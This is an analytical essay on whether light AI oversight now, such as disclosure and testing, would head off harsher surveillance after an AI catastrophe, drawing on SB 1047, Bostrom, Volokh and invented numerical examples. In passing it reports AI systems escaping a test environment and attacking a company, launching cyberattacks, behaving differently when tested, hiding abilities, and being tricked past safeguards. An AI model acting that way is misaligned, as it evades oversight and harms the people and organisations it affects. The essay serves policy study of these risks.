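# Whether Modest AI Oversight Now Prevents Harsher Surveillance After an AI Catastrophe

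## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety policy covers the laws, official standards and company commitments through which governments and firms try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the term in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal for managing emerging risks to public safety. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a much-disputed 2024 bill, set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and, after amendment, also required a training cost above $100 million.

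Some critics object that such policy leads to surveillance and centralized control. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and would concentrate power.

Some safety advocates answer that leaving AI unregulated is the greater danger to liberty. They argue that a disaster involving AI would frighten voters and officials, and that the government would respond with emergency powers far more intrusive than the AI rules now under discussion. On this view, a few duties on a few companies are a small burden to accept to avoid that. The early-oversight argument is the claim that modest oversight now makes harsh surveillance after an AI disaster less likely or less severe.

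### Four premises

The argument depends on four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe is plausible.
2. Governments would answer it with intrusive surveillance.
3. Modest oversight lowers the chance of that outcome, or its severity.
4. Modest oversight does not itself grow into the same thing.

The conclusion compares two futures, so a failure at any step weakens the argument. If oversight prevents some surveillance after a disaster but leads to just as much by expanding gradually, liberty gains nothing. If governments would not respond to a disaster with surveillance, the argument from liberty fails, though modest oversight may still be worth having for the lives it saves.

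Modest oversight means requiring developers of the most capable models to disclose safety plans, report incidents and have their models tested, without monitoring the public. Surveillance means collecting information about identifiable people, such as who they are, what they say or what they compute, for use by a state or at its demand. Emergency powers legally allow a government to act without the usual legislative steps in a declared or claimed emergency.

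An AI catastrophe is an event with mass casualties or very large damage in which an AI system plays a main part, and after which governments still function. The last condition excludes human extinction, since nobody would remain to order surveillance. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) groups bad outcomes into three kinds: misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of human control over AI systems; and concentration of power in a few hands. Misuse, or a loss of control that society survived, could set off the emergency response the argument predicts. Concentration of power fits the argument less well, because a surveillance state could be one form of it.

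According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and epidemics as emergencies that call for "mass monitoring and prevention". This supports the premise that an AI catastrophe is plausible, or at least that officials think it is. It is much weaker evidence about surveillance, because the same phrase applies to earthquakes and need not mean watching people.

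### Where the argument comes from

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The state passed a weaker transparency law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (early 2026) took the same approach. *Locked Down*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, recounts that during 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke out of testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from a British government test environment. The FRONTIER Act was before Congress by that summer, and members introduced more bills late in the year.

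The best-known warning about delay is *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that waiting might produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress and still failed to prevent harm. It called for published safety policies and risk evaluations with some means of checking them, incentives for companies to make those policies effective, and simple, narrow rules. Anthropic had a commercial interest in what the rules would look like. The statement warns of bad regulation of AI companies and does not mention surveillance or emergency powers.

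The debate over SB 1047 shows the same pattern. The bill required developers of the largest models to write and publish a safety plan, test for severe dangers and report incidents. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called it "light-touch" (Fortune, 2024). In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2024) described it as a "bare minimum" that left developers to assess their own risks. In theses published that year, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation took a similar view of safety tests and disclosures for the leading labs, though only as a temporary measure.

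Opponents disputed the label. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who became one of the bill's most prominent critics, called it "a sweeping bill" in *What Comes After SB 1047?* and listed its parts: liability, an auditing industry, whistleblower protections, and identity checks on data-center customers. Others went much further, including one advocacy group that said the bill would give a new state office "police powers". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, replied that the office could not order arrests or block a model's release, and that the state attorney general was responsible for enforcement. Legislators later removed the office from the bill.

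Part of this dispute was about the danger itself. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball allowed that if the feared harms were foreseeable, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to reduce them, but he denied that they were foreseeable in 2024. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he also rejected the supporters' claim that waiting for firmer evidence would mean waiting too long. How light a rule looks depends on how large a risk the reader thinks it addresses, so calling a bill "light-touch" does not settle the disagreement about risk.

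The reasons people gave for opposing the bill had little to do with surveillance. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). OpenAI warned of a patchwork of state laws and of businesses leaving California. Representative Nancy Pelosi urged a veto to protect innovation.

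Mowshowitz gave the fullest version of the warning during that campaign. In *Guide to SB 1047*, written as thezvi, he argued that a lack of regulation makes a critical harm more likely, that such a harm would bring loud demands for action, and that the resulting bill would be "vastly worse and harsher" than SB 1047. He added that legislators acting in a hurry, without the information that disclosure rules provide, would probably choose badly. The early-oversight argument has the same structure, but Mowshowitz measured harshness by the burden on AI development, so his forecast could come true without anyone reading private messages.

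### From bad regulation to surveillance

Few advocates argue outright that modest AI oversight now would prevent harsher surveillance after a catastrophe. Leicht, writing in the summer of 2026, comes closest. He wants Congress to pass "minimally viable legislation" soon, partly because laws written late and in reaction have often given the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which widened American investigators' powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. His main worry, though, is government control over who may build, release and use advanced AI. He discusses surveillance chiefly as a way to keep that control, with governments using AI to monitor rival developers and the use of advanced chips.

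Ball arrived at a related position from the other side of the SB 1047 debate. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he still opposes nearly all AI regulation but supports rules on catastrophic risk. He expects the national-security agencies to get involved whatever happens, and he wants the law to limit their role before they try to keep frontier AI for themselves. He thinks such a monopoly would be an instrument of tyranny and would deprive ordinary people of the technology. His argument is still mainly against state control of AI, so his support shows that the case for early rules also appeals to people who fear something else more than AI.

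These warnings need different evidence. A badly drafted licensing law would confirm Anthropic's, and a secret government list of approved AI users would confirm much of what Leicht and Ball fear. The early-oversight argument requires a response to disaster that extends to people's identities, communications or computing. Most of its apparent supporters have made a weaker claim, and quotations about "knee-jerk regulation" are not enough to support the stronger one.

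Some people worried about AI disasters want emergency powers. An April 2026 opinion piece in The Progressive calls for legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. TIME reported on a London think tank's proposal to let British officials compel information from technology companies and restrict public access to models in an emergency. Both proposals target companies and their systems. An emergency power can therefore be narrow, and creating one does not in itself bring about harsher surveillance.

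### Five degrees of intrusion

Words such as "oversight" and "control" hide large differences in what a rule does to people. The following scale separates them.

| Degree | What the state requires | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | A small number of firms |
| 2. Testing | Developers test models for dangerous abilities or admit outside testers | The same firms |
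| 3. Licensing | Developers obtain official approval before they release a model | The same firms, and indirectly everyone who wants to use the model |
| 4. Identification | Sellers of chips, computing or AI services record who their customers are | Customers, from large companies down to individual users |
| 5. Monitoring | Companies or agencies watch people's messages or computing | Potentially anyone who uses a computer |

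Modest oversight consists of disclosure and testing. Surveillance begins with identifying people. Licensing restricts companies more than modest oversight does, but it is not surveillance, because an official can block a model without learning anything about the people who would have used it.

Part of SB 1047 falls outside the modest end of the scale. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, payment details and internet addresses of any customer buying enough computing to train a model it covered. That much computing is so expensive that nearly all of these customers would have been companies, so the rule would have had almost no effect on the public. Even so, a bill that its supporters called light-touch contained a customer-identification rule, and a critic could fairly ask what would keep the threshold high.

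Identification can also spread without a catastrophe or pressure from safety advocates. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) points out that the Trump administration introduced bank-style identity checks on buyers of certain AI chips in January 2026, with little public protest. Alexander was defending a plan to track AI chips under an agreement between the United States and China, which he compared to the ordinary rules that banks and drug factories already follow.

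He also describes a borderline case of monitoring. OpenAI had banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police about the person's chats, and the company's leaders decided against it. A company's review of conversations under its own policy falls outside the definition of surveillance. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when they should pass such material to the police. A legal duty to pass it on would bring the practice within degree 5.

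### Growth over time

The argument assumes that modest oversight stays modest, and two terms describe how it might not. In a slippery slope, accepting one measure makes a later, stronger measure more likely. In a ratchet, government powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, is a common safeguard against both. Resilience is an alternative to limits on AI models. It means helping society withstand and recover from misuse of AI, through measures such as better software security.

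Anthropic itself now supports stricter regulation than it once did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that transparency was the right approach while the risks remained unclear. He now wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block or reverse releases, which comes close to licensing. A critic could call this change a slippery slope. Amodei attributes it to new evidence, above all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and a response to new evidence is a slippery slope only if the earlier laws made the later demand easier to meet. He gives the critic some support by writing that safety advocates had favored early measures partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the future". But he also proposes new limits on state surveillance, including an end to bulk analysis of personal data that agencies buy from private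 companies, so people who support stronger control of models need not support more surveillance of people.

Ball worries about path dependency, the tendency of early choices to constrain later ones. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he says that premature rules could cause the outcomes they are supposed to prevent. He still supports SB 53, so he evidently does not think that every early rule carries that risk to the same degree. Other skeptics point to what some people in AI policy say about the long run. One reply to *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* quotes a policy figure who saw no plausible future after human-level AI without global surveillance or centralized power. The remark explains why skeptics distrust assurances about modest first steps, though one person's view does not establish a movement's plan.

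### Which evidence bears on which premise

AI incidents and tests of what models can do are evidence about whether a catastrophe is plausible. Evidence about whether governments would respond to one with surveillance comes from the history of terrorist attacks and the pandemic, cross-country statistics on emergencies and rights, and surveys on how readily people trade liberty for safety. Existing emergency laws show what officials could do without asking a legislature.

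Evidence that modest oversight would help is harder to find. Researchers can describe in theory how it might work, and the nearest historical test is to compare technologies that governments regulated before a disaster with those they regulated only afterwards. The useful evidence on whether oversight grows is the wording of the AI laws (whom they cover, what officials may demand, whether they expire) and the later history of other controls that began small.

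Government responses to the incidents of 2026 are the only direct evidence about AI, both on how governments would be expected to respond to a catastrophe and on how early rules grow. But those incidents caused nothing like mass casualties, so if governments reacted mildly, that would be weak evidence that they would show restraint after a catastrophe.

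## How early oversight could reduce later surveillance

A law that makes an AI developer publish a safety plan puts no limit on what a frightened government may do to the public years later. If modest oversight reduces surveillance after an AI catastrophe, it has to do so indirectly. There are three ways it might:

- It may prevent the disaster, so that no emergency response follows.
- It may give officials information and trained staff, so that they can deal with the cause of a disaster and need not watch everyone.
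- It may supply a legal framework that legislators can extend in a crisis, in place of one they draft in a hurry.

### Preventing the disaster

Requiring developers to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, gives them a chance to find those abilities before release, when they can still add safeguards, restrict access or wait. Requiring them to publish their safety plans lets outside experts look for gaps. A report of an incident at one company can alert others to a fault in their own models. Somebody still has to act on these findings, because modest oversight does not let an official block a release.

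Such weak rules may not prevent much. Most leading developers already publish safety plans, so a duty to publish changes little for them, and a company that must keep to its plan may write a vaguer one. Tests can miss an ability, and some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it. Incident reports help only if a small incident comes before the large one and somebody notices it. Licensing would probably prevent more than disclosure and testing, which are most likely to prevent harm from carelessness, such as a company releasing a model without checking what it can do. Disclosure and testing offer much less protection against a reckless developer or a model that hides its abilities.

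### Information and trained staff

Suppose attackers use an AI model to shut down hospital computers across a country. Officials who have been reading incident reports and test results may know which models can carry out such an attack, how people get access to them and which safeguards have failed before. They can then ask the developer to suspend one model, or tell hospitals which flaw to repair. Officials without that knowledge can't narrow down who might attack next, so they may turn to broad monitoring, which requires little understanding of the cause.

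Staff matter for a similar reason. A government that employs AI engineers can put them in charge of responding to a catastrophe. Without them, it will probably turn to the police and intelligence agencies, which are practiced at collecting information about people.

Aviation is an encouraging precedent. Investigators study every airplane crash in depth, and American regulators keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of more advanced AI, discuss this record in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AI companies can learn from failures in the same way. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace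 the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

If that is right, officials will learn from incident reports what a model did but seldom why. The reports would still help keep a response narrow, since a company can withdraw a model even if nobody fully understands it.

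Information about models does less to narrow the response after an attack than after an accident. After a loss of control, the cause is a system that a company may be able to switch off. Investigators of deliberate misuse will want to know who the attacker was and who else might try, and rules for developers do not provide that information.

### A framework for the policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why governments act on an issue when they do. He observed that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Specialists may refine a proposal for years before anyone in power sees a need for it. A policy window opens briefly when a problem has officials' attention, a workable proposal is available and the political mood favors action. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs use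 the window to present proposals they already favor as solutions to that problem.

On this account, the laws a legislature passes after a disaster depend heavily on proposals drafted beforehand. Legislators who already have an AI safety law can strengthen its tests, widen its reporting duties or give more staff to the agency that enforces it. If there is no such law, the most complete proposals may come from security agencies that already wanted wider powers.

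However, preparing for a crisis helps any group that does it. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that some American officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government before September 11, 2001, and used the attacks as an opportunity to do so, although the terrorists were based mainly in Afghanistan. They conclude that people who want limits on AI should have plans and allies ready. The example also shows that people can use a crisis for a purpose that has little to do with its cause. A law on AI developers would not stop a legislature from also passing a surveillance law.

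Opportunities to pass AI rules can also arise without a disaster. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described one after the American elections of November 2026. Members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation, but the president, whose administration preferred light regulation, could veto any bill. Londoño thought this left room for light rules. If he is right, a modest framework could pass while officials are still fairly calm.

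### Why dangerous technology creates pressure for surveillance

The argument that early oversight protects liberty assumes that a disaster would push governments toward surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of why it might in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial and some have been harmful, but nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which stands for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

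Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this early might ban research in nuclear physics, but someone would leak the secret or discover it again. After several cities were destroyed, he thinks, governments could probably find the will to confiscate glass and batteries. They would enforce this with paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

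His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation.
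3. People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Many AI catastrophes would be much smaller. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

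The first feature creates the pressure for surveillance. If a small group can easily cause mass destruction, the threat of punishment will not deter everyone who might do it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. Keeping the method secret or its ingredients scarce may also fail. That leaves preventive policing, which means watching citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

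Nick Bostrom's extreme example is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and alerts officials to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of global output. Societies might drift toward such a system through a series of convenient steps, or a visible danger might scare states into building it quickly. If a few great cities were destroyed, he expects the public would strongly support even a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

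These conclusions come from a thought experiment and fit some dangers better than others. When the threat comes from a few powerful actors, such as states with a reason to strike first, Bostrom doubts that watching the public would help and thinks it could even make war more likely. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could be a threat of this kind. The pressure for mass surveillance therefore depends on who can do the damage. Watching a few companies may be enough if only they can build and run dangerous models, but officials have a reason to watch everybody if anyone can run one on a home computer.

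Bostrom adds that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and expertise. During that period, screening the few people who have access can allow more time for other protections. This is the paper's best support for modest oversight, but it applies only while dangerous AI remains hard to build and obtain.

Critics have disputed the vulnerable world hypothesis itself. In an early response, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not guaranteed. The first objection only partly answers Bostrom, who worries that a handful of such people would be enough to cause one.

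### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom acknowledges that strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views and make ordinary people more guarded. He also warns that a monitoring system takes years to build, while a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. One answer would be to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. Safeguards might reduce the risk, for example by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates. He does not say whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh the harms.

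Bostrom comes close to the early-oversight argument when he suggests that a well-intentioned and relatively careful project, begun in a calm period, might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a more dangerous project begun in a crisis. But the project he has in mind is itself a surveillance system, so a critic could cite the passage as evidence that early action leads to surveillance.

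An advocate who applies the same reasoning to disclosure and testing has to show that these milder rules would satisfy a frightened public or make the crash program unnecessary. Bostrom does not argue that they would. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, though the customer checks go beyond modest oversight. He warns that these measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time.

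### A worked example with invented numbers

Oversight could lower the risk of surveillance in some ways and raise it in others. A calculation shows how these effects trade off. All its numbers, including the intrusion scores, are invented, so it doesn't estimate the real risks.

Suppose a harsh response to a disaster, such as lasting surveillance of most people's messages, scores 100, and the modest rules score 2. If those rules grow into something more intrusive without a disaster, the result scores 30. The chance of such growth is g, and all the chances cover the same period.

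| Invented quantity | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Chance of a harsh response if one happens | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Severity of a harsh response | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the rules themselves | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of growth without a disaster | 0 | g |
| Severity of that growth | 0 | 30 |

Expected intrusion is the severity of each outcome multiplied by its chance. Without oversight it comes to:

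0.20 × 0.6 × 100 = 12

With oversight, the burden comes from the rules themselves, their possible growth in the 84 percent of cases where no disaster happens, and the harsh response in the other 16 percent.

2 + (0.84 × g × 30) + (0.16 × 0.5 × 100) = 10 + 25.2g

The two paths have equal expected intrusion when 25.2g = 2, so g is about 0.08. With these invented numbers, oversight reduces expected intrusion if the chance of growth is below roughly 8 percent and increases it if the chance is higher. The margin is small, so someone who accepts every other number but thinks rules of this kind grow one time in ten could still reject the conclusion. Arguments about slippery slopes and the ratchet are about how often such rules grow, and why.

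The answer also depends on whether oversight makes a harsh response less likely. When a crisis comes, officials may already have an agency, reporting channels and legal powers that they can redirect toward the public. If having these raises the chance of a harsh response from 0.5 to 0.7, expected intrusion with oversight becomes 2 + (0.16 × 0.7 × 100), or 13.2, even if oversight never expands. That is more intrusion than expected without oversight, even though oversight still prevents a fifth of the disasters.

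The next table changes one invented number at a time.

| Invented change to the path with oversight | Expected intrusion if g is zero | Chance of growth at which the paths are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8% |
| Oversight prevents no disasters (chance stays at 0.20) | 12 | 0% |
| Oversight does not make a harsh response less likely (0.6) | 11.6 | 1.6% |
| The harsh response is milder (severity 80) | 8.4 | 14% |
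| A harsh response is more likely (0.7) | 13.2 | None: oversight always loses |

The argument depends largely on whether early oversight makes a catastrophe less likely. In the example, weak rules that prevent nothing lead to at least as much expected intrusion as having no rules. The original chance of a catastrophe also matters. Suppose that oversight always removes a fifth of the risk and everything else stays the same. It then reduces expected intrusion only if the original chance is above 10 percent, because the rules intrude by a fixed amount, and below that level this exceeds the intrusion they are expected to prevent. This is one reason people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely find the argument weak, even when they share the concern for liberty behind it.

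Early oversight adds most to the risk of a harsh response when it keeps records about people. An agency that wanted to read private messages would have little use for safety plans and test results, but more use for a register of everyone who buys computing power. A customer-identification rule therefore adds more to that risk than a disclosure rule does.

### Disasters with no aftermath, or the wrong lesson

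The example covers only disasters that leave a functioning government, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the worst AI disaster would not leave one. They argue that "Superintelligences don’t give warning shots," meaning that an AI system far more capable than humans would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. In their view, humanity would already have lost by the time such a system acted against it.

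If they are right, the argument about surveillance doesn't cover part of the danger from AI. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that half the disasters in the example would kill everyone. The chance of a disaster that leaves survivors falls to 0.10 without oversight and 0.08 with it. Expected intrusion is then 6 with or without oversight, even if the rules never grow, so early oversight no longer has an advantage for liberty. Human extinction is a separate and far stronger reason to prevent the disaster.

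Yudkowsky and Soares expect any survivable disaster to come from a much weaker AI system, and they fear that people would misread the disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was the wrong people having the technology and that the companies needed to move faster to build defenses. If the terrorist had first tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, companies might conclude that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

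Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main precedent. Experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scientists still dispute whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, yet such research was still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025.

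This weakens the idea that a disaster leads governments to address its cause. It also casts some doubt on the prediction of a harsh response, because governments that do little after a disaster do not build a surveillance state. The pandemic is only mixed evidence for that doubt, since a government can neglect laboratory safety and still monitor the public for other reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people have to prepare before a warning comes, because it helps only those who are ready to use it. Their argument supports having a framework in place before a crisis. But the framework they want is a ban on building superintelligence, and they would not expect disclosure and testing to be enough.

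### Failures that safety measures postpone

Preventing small disasters could also make a later one worse. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne give an example in *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophical study of how humanity might survive advanced AI. In their "Crucial Scenario", a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts the development of more powerful systems. In 2040 one of them gets past the old safety measure and destroys humanity.

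They therefore distinguish preventing accidents from using accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. An accident is more likely to win that support if it is large, if AI clearly caused it and if engineers could not easily have avoided it with a small correction. They suggest that people who put their hopes in such a ban may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing models beforehand, because liability is less likely to prevent the accident.

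Cappelen and Hawthorne give a more general version with another philosopher, Josh Dever, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025). A climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. They suggest counting an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
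2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that the safety measures should not be provided. In the paper, this is a puzzle about which premise to reject, and there are three replies. An optimist can deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Someone who favors mitigation can deny that later failures must be worse, because society may learn to limit the damage. A third reply is that we should count the total harm over time rather than the first failure.

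The paper replies that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief period in which danger outpaces safety could be disastrous. This reply is strongest against the hope of keeping extremely powerful AI safe indefinitely. It is less persuasive about total harm. The paper imagines a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is larger, but it is still plainly right. The paper responds that AI may differ because an early disaster could prevent a later one, and it admits that the calculation then becomes delicate.

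The reasoning in both papers also applies to surveillance, though neither is about it. If oversight prevented the small disasters but not a larger one, the public might demand a harsher response. In the invented example, a rise in severity from 100 to 125 on the path with oversight would cancel the whole benefit, even if the rules did not grow.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, a very large one might come too late for any response, and a suitable one might never happen. They would rather use the social unrest that follows when AI rapidly replaces workers to build support for a ban, though they admit that this strategy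 could also produce an authoritarian backlash.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they do not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to work hard after an accident to turn it into effective policy. This makes their position much more compatible with early oversight, since a government can require tests now and still plan to learn from whatever the tests miss. But their answer is hard to reconcile with their earlier suggestion that liability may be preferable because it prevents fewer accidents.

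A commenter on the LessWrong forum raised a different objection to the climbing argument, saying that the main safety measure many advocates want is a pause or a halt, which in the example means the climber comes down. This objection defends a ban on more powerful AI against the climbing argument, but it does little to defend modest oversight, which lets development continue.

Incident reporting is a better defense of modest oversight. The Crucial Scenario depends on nobody acting after the city survives, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. If the developer had to report how close the city came to destruction, officials would have a reason to act in 2030, without the deaths. It is uncertain whether they would act as readily on a report as on a ruined city, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe a weak reaction to earlier warning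 signs, which suggests that many would not.

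## Why early controls might grow

In the worked example, modest oversight lost its advantage once the chance that it would grow passed about 8 percent. Nobody can measure that chance directly, but critics' explanations of how one rule leads to another suggest that some AI rules are much more likely to grow than others.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) explains in detail how a first step can lead to later ones. He argues that other voters may see the difference between a first step and the feared later one and still want to go further, so pointing out the difference, as defenders of the first step often do, doesn't answer the worry. For example, testing an AI model is easy to distinguish from reading its users' messages, but a future legislature might still choose to allow the second.

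Limited controls do not inevitably lead to extensive ones. Suppose 30 percent of voters want no street cameras, 40 percent want a limited system and 30 percent want an extensive one, and people at each extreme prefer the limited system to the opposite extreme. The moderates can join those who want extensive cameras to install a limited system, then join those who want none to block any expansion. A critic who argues that modest AI oversight would grow therefore has to explain why moderates could not keep it limited.

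### A first rule that makes the next one cheaper

One reason early controls might grow is cost. Volokh imagines a different city, where 20 percent of voters oppose all street cameras. Another 20 percent want cameras only if the police soon erase the recordings and do not use face recognition. The other 60 percent want face recognition and permanent archives. Thirty percent of the people who want cameras think buying the equipment costs too much. Volokh assumes a proposal needs roughly 55 percent of the vote to pass.

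| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Extensive system, before the city owns cameras | 42% |
| Limited system, before the city owns cameras | 56% |
| Upgrade from limited to extensive, once the cameras are up | 60% |

The extensive system fails if the city votes on it directly, but the limited system passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, people no longer object to the expense, and the upgrade to the extensive system passes too, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The people who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring about the extensive system, which was the result they most opposed.

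Volokh advises voters to ask what information, tools, experience and legal powers a first rule would give the government, and which later measures those would make cheaper. For AI, the clearest example is a customer-identification rule like the one in SB 1047. Data-center operators would have to build systems to check identities and store records. A later legislature could then, at little extra cost, lower the threshold to reach small companies and individuals, or require operators to record what each customer computes.

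Safety plans and test results do little to lower the cost of surveillance, but incident reporting could. If the law counts misuse as an incident, developers have to detect misuse in order to report it, and one way to detect it is to review users' conversations. A reporting duty could therefore encourage companies to keep and search more of those conversations, and a later law could require them to give the results to the police. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring reports to describe how the model failed and omit who was using it. Volokh similarly suggests that a city could deliberately buy camera equipment that does not work with face recognition.

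### A first rule that changes opinion

A law can also persuade people that its purpose is legitimate. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police needed neither a warrant nor probable cause to obtain a list of the numbers a person had dialed. In 2001 Congress debated similar tracking of email addresses and website visits as part of the PATRIOT Act. Volokh observes that people on both sides mostly took the telephone rule for granted and argued over whether the internet was similar.

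He thinks it is often reasonable for people who lack the time to study a question to assume that lawmakers probably had good grounds for what they did. He conjectures that the effect is stronger when the subject seems to need expert judgment, when many people have no firm opinion and when the public trusts the lawmakers. AI regulation clearly seems to need expert judgment. How well it meets the other two conditions depends on the country and the time.

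Whether early controls grow depends heavily on the lesson people draw from them. The public might conclude from red-light cameras that the police may photograph offenders, or that they may record everything in public places. Similarly, people might conclude from a law on testing frontier models that a company should check an unusually powerful product before selling it, or that large-scale computing is dangerous and officials should know who is doing it. Only the second conclusion helps people who want surveillance. Legislators can write the narrower purpose into the law, but Volokh warns that people forget the original debate, and later advocates may cite the law in support of something else.

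### A first rule that shifts political power

A new program creates employees and beneficiaries who want it to grow. A law can also shrink the group that would resist the next one. Volokh imagines an electorate divided evenly between gun owners, who oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, and non-owners, who favor it by 75 to 25. The ban narrowly fails. A costly training requirement then discourages new buyers until owners make up only 40 percent of the electorate. The ban now has 53 percent support, although neither group has changed its views.

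An AI testing law would create a public agency and probably an auditing industry, and both would gain from more testing. If the cost of compliance drove out small developers and those who publish their models for anyone to download, the law would remove some of the strongest opponents of stricter rules. A law that covers only the largest companies is less likely to do this.

A lack of rules also shifts power to industry. Volokh describes how a newly legal marijuana industry could grow rich enough to lobby successfully against a ban on its advertising. A lightly regulated AI industry could likewise become strong enough to defeat controls on itself. But its strength may do little to protect the public from surveillance, because a company that fights hard against licensing may care much less about a duty to identify its customers.

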